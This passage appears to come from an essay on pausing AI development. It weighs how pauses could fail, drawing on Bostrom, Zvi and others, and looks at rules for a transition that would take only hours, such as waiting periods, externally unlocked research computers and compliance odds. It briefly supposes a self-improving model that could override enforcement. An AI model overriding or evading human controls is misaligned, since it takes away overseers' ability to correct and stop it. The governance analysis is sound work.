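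Some dangers would grow during a pause. People would live longer with the risks of existing AI, which a better system might have helped to reduce. Hardware and algorithms could also keep improving, so progress could jump when the pause ended. In the extreme case, anyone could eventually build superintelligence on a home computer, and no government could control it. Limits on new data centres would address only the hardware, and improvements in algorithms are much harder to stop.

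Supporters of a pause could also lose credibility. If the pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that mattered. If nobody paused and nothing terrible happened, people might stop listening to those who had given the warning. Tying the pause to measured capabilities helps avoid pausing too early. The loss of trust after a warning is partly unavoidable, because a disaster with a 10% risk usually won't happen, even if the estimate was right.

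Other failures would come from the political reaction. A campaign might draw governments' attention to AI's military value and so intensify the race. It might also turn some supporters to violence, or lead companies to unite defensively and sideline their own safety researchers. A recession caused by the pause could leave people fighting over what remained. So far, company leaders have mostly joined the call to slow down, while much of the resistance has come from the White House. Bostrom adds that even a failed campaign might do some good, for instance by making funding for safety research look like a moderate compromise.

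Badly written rules could produce paperwork instead of safety. Zvi doubts that regulators can write requirements for risk reports that would stop a determined company from complying only on paper. Evaluators working inside the companies might notice this, but he reports that companies have not given them all the access employees have, partly to protect their secrets.

Finally, a pause might never end. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off the plunge into cold water. Leaders who are neither old nor ill could always prefer to wait a few more decades, and so might their successors. The authority enforcing the pause could also become tyrannical. An expiry date would help, because supporters would have to win the argument again each time they wanted to renew the pause. But a government that expected the pause to end might quietly prepare to race.

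Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and some of them exclude each other. For example, a pause that countries evade on a large scale is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban. The list is therefore more useful as a guide to designing a pause than as a reason to reject every pause. No single design deals well with both permanence and evasion. Short pauses that end automatically avoid the risk of permanence, but strict worldwide pauses do the most to stop evasion.

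### If the change took hours

If a transition took a decade, people could correct a poorly chosen rule along the way. If it took hours, they would have to choose the rules, check that everyone was following them and build the means of enforcement before it began. They might also get no warning. Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting some settings.

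A monthly limit on risk would be useless unless assessors could predict the jump, because the first report would come weeks too late. MacAskill's convention would work only if its threshold lay well below the level at which the transition could start. Pauses at set capability levels would likewise need very wide margins. Vaccines, secure networks and other defences would help only if they were already in place.

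A waiting period is better suited to a transition that would take only hours. A two-week wait is longer than the whole transition would last, so a company that obeyed the rule couldn't go through many generations of models in a day. The rule would have to cover a model that improves its own software without new training, and people would need a way to enforce it that the machine couldn't override. For example, research computers could be designed not to run a new model until someone outside the company unlocked them.

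Every capable competitor would also have to comply. In a slower transition, other countries might discover a violation within months and respond, but if the change took hours, a single violation could be decisive. Suppose each competitor has a 99% chance of obeying the rules in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody breaks the rules for ten years is then 82% with two competitors and 13% with twenty. A joint limit is therefore much more likely to hold if countries agree on it while only a few companies can build the most advanced systems.
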